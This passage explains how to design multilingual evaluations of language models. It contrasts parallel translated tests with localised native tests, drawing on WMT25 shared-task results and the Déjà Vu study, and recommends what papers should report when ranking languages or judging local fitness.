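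In June 2026, the team reported a bug that had left out the accompanying text for some questions in two of the tests. Correcting it changed some scores slightly. The missing text was part of the language-and-task effect, so it mostly cancels out when models are compared with each other in Arabic, unless some models guessed better without it. In a comparison between Arabic and English, the bug could have made the models look weak in Arabic.

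*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a shared task at the machine translation conference WMT that used both parallel and localised questions. Twenty models were given the same 90 puzzle questions in 15 languages. The puzzles were about little-known languages and came from a linguistics contest for school students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in all 15 languages, but its lead over GPT-4.1 ranged from 3.1 points out of 100 in Estonian to 25.6 in Korean.

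All the questions came from the same five contest problems, so these 15 results are not independent evidence that Gemini is better. A model that happened to suit those problems would lead in every language. Separate tasks for each language would give stronger evidence that Gemini's lead is general, though they could not show why it is larger in Korean.

Even with identical puzzles, the ranking of languages by score was hard to explain. Claude 4 scored 24.6 in English, its lowest result in any language, and 35.5 in Portuguese. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that language may affect how models approach the puzzles, but that repeating the test in one language might produce similar variation. Repeated runs would show whether the ranking is stable.

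For the localised part, the team adapted 100 open-ended requests to each place. Of these, 46 mentioned the local language or country, for example by asking for an idiom. People rated the answers of 16 models in ten languages for naturalness, coherence and how well they followed instructions. GPT-4.1 averaged the highest, at 6.13 out of 7, just ahead of Gemini at 6.09. On the puzzles, however, it had averaged 23.4 points to Gemini's 36.3, so the puzzle scores would be little help to someone choosing a model to write local news articles.

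Overall averages are fair only if every model is tested in the same languages. WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026), which describes the next edition, warns teams that they may not get a fair overall ranking if they enter only some languages. For example, a model that isn't tested in Yoruba could have a higher average than a better model that is.

### Choosing a design for each claim

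To rank languages by a model's skill, researchers need a parallel test with carefully checked translations and labels. Their paper should report the error rate in each language, how closely annotators or graders agree, and which questions became easier or harder in translation. It should also show whether the ranking stays the same when those questions are removed, when the test is repeated and when other models are tested. If the tasks differ between languages, the paper should not rank the languages.

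To show that an effect recurs, researchers can use a different task in each language, provided they choose the tasks before seeing whether the effect appears. For each language, the paper should give the scores with and without the intervention, the margin of error and the number of questions. It should also state the minimum number of languages in which the effect holds.

The number of questions needed to show a difference between two models can vary widely by language. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on translated requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. A few Hebrew requests were enough to show a significant difference between the models, but 300 Chinese requests were not. The Chinese result does not show that the models are equally good in Chinese.

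Researchers should test a model on native questions similar to the work it will do to judge whether it is fit for local use. Translated tests can help them shortlist models, since Thellmann and colleagues found that some predict native scores well. But translation can also favour one model. Kreutzer and colleagues machine-translated requests in five languages into another language and back, then compared Aya Expanse 8B with Gemma 2 9B. Aya's lead in win rate grew from 0.18 to 0.32 when a larger Aya model translated the requests, but by only 0.02 when Google Translate did.

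A paper on local use should state who wrote and checked the questions, which country and dialect they represent, and how people from that place judged the answers. It should report each task separately and describe the errors, since a wrong dose in a medical reply matters more than an awkward phrase. Kreutzer and colleagues also recommend publishing the exact prompts and the models' outputs. In their tests on German exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of three models with one wording of the instructions and last with another.

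Local users also need to know whether a model is good enough, which a ranking doesn't show. If a clinic requires 95% accuracy and a model answers 190 of 200 suitable questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 91% to 97%. The clinic would need a larger test before relying on the model, whatever its score in English.
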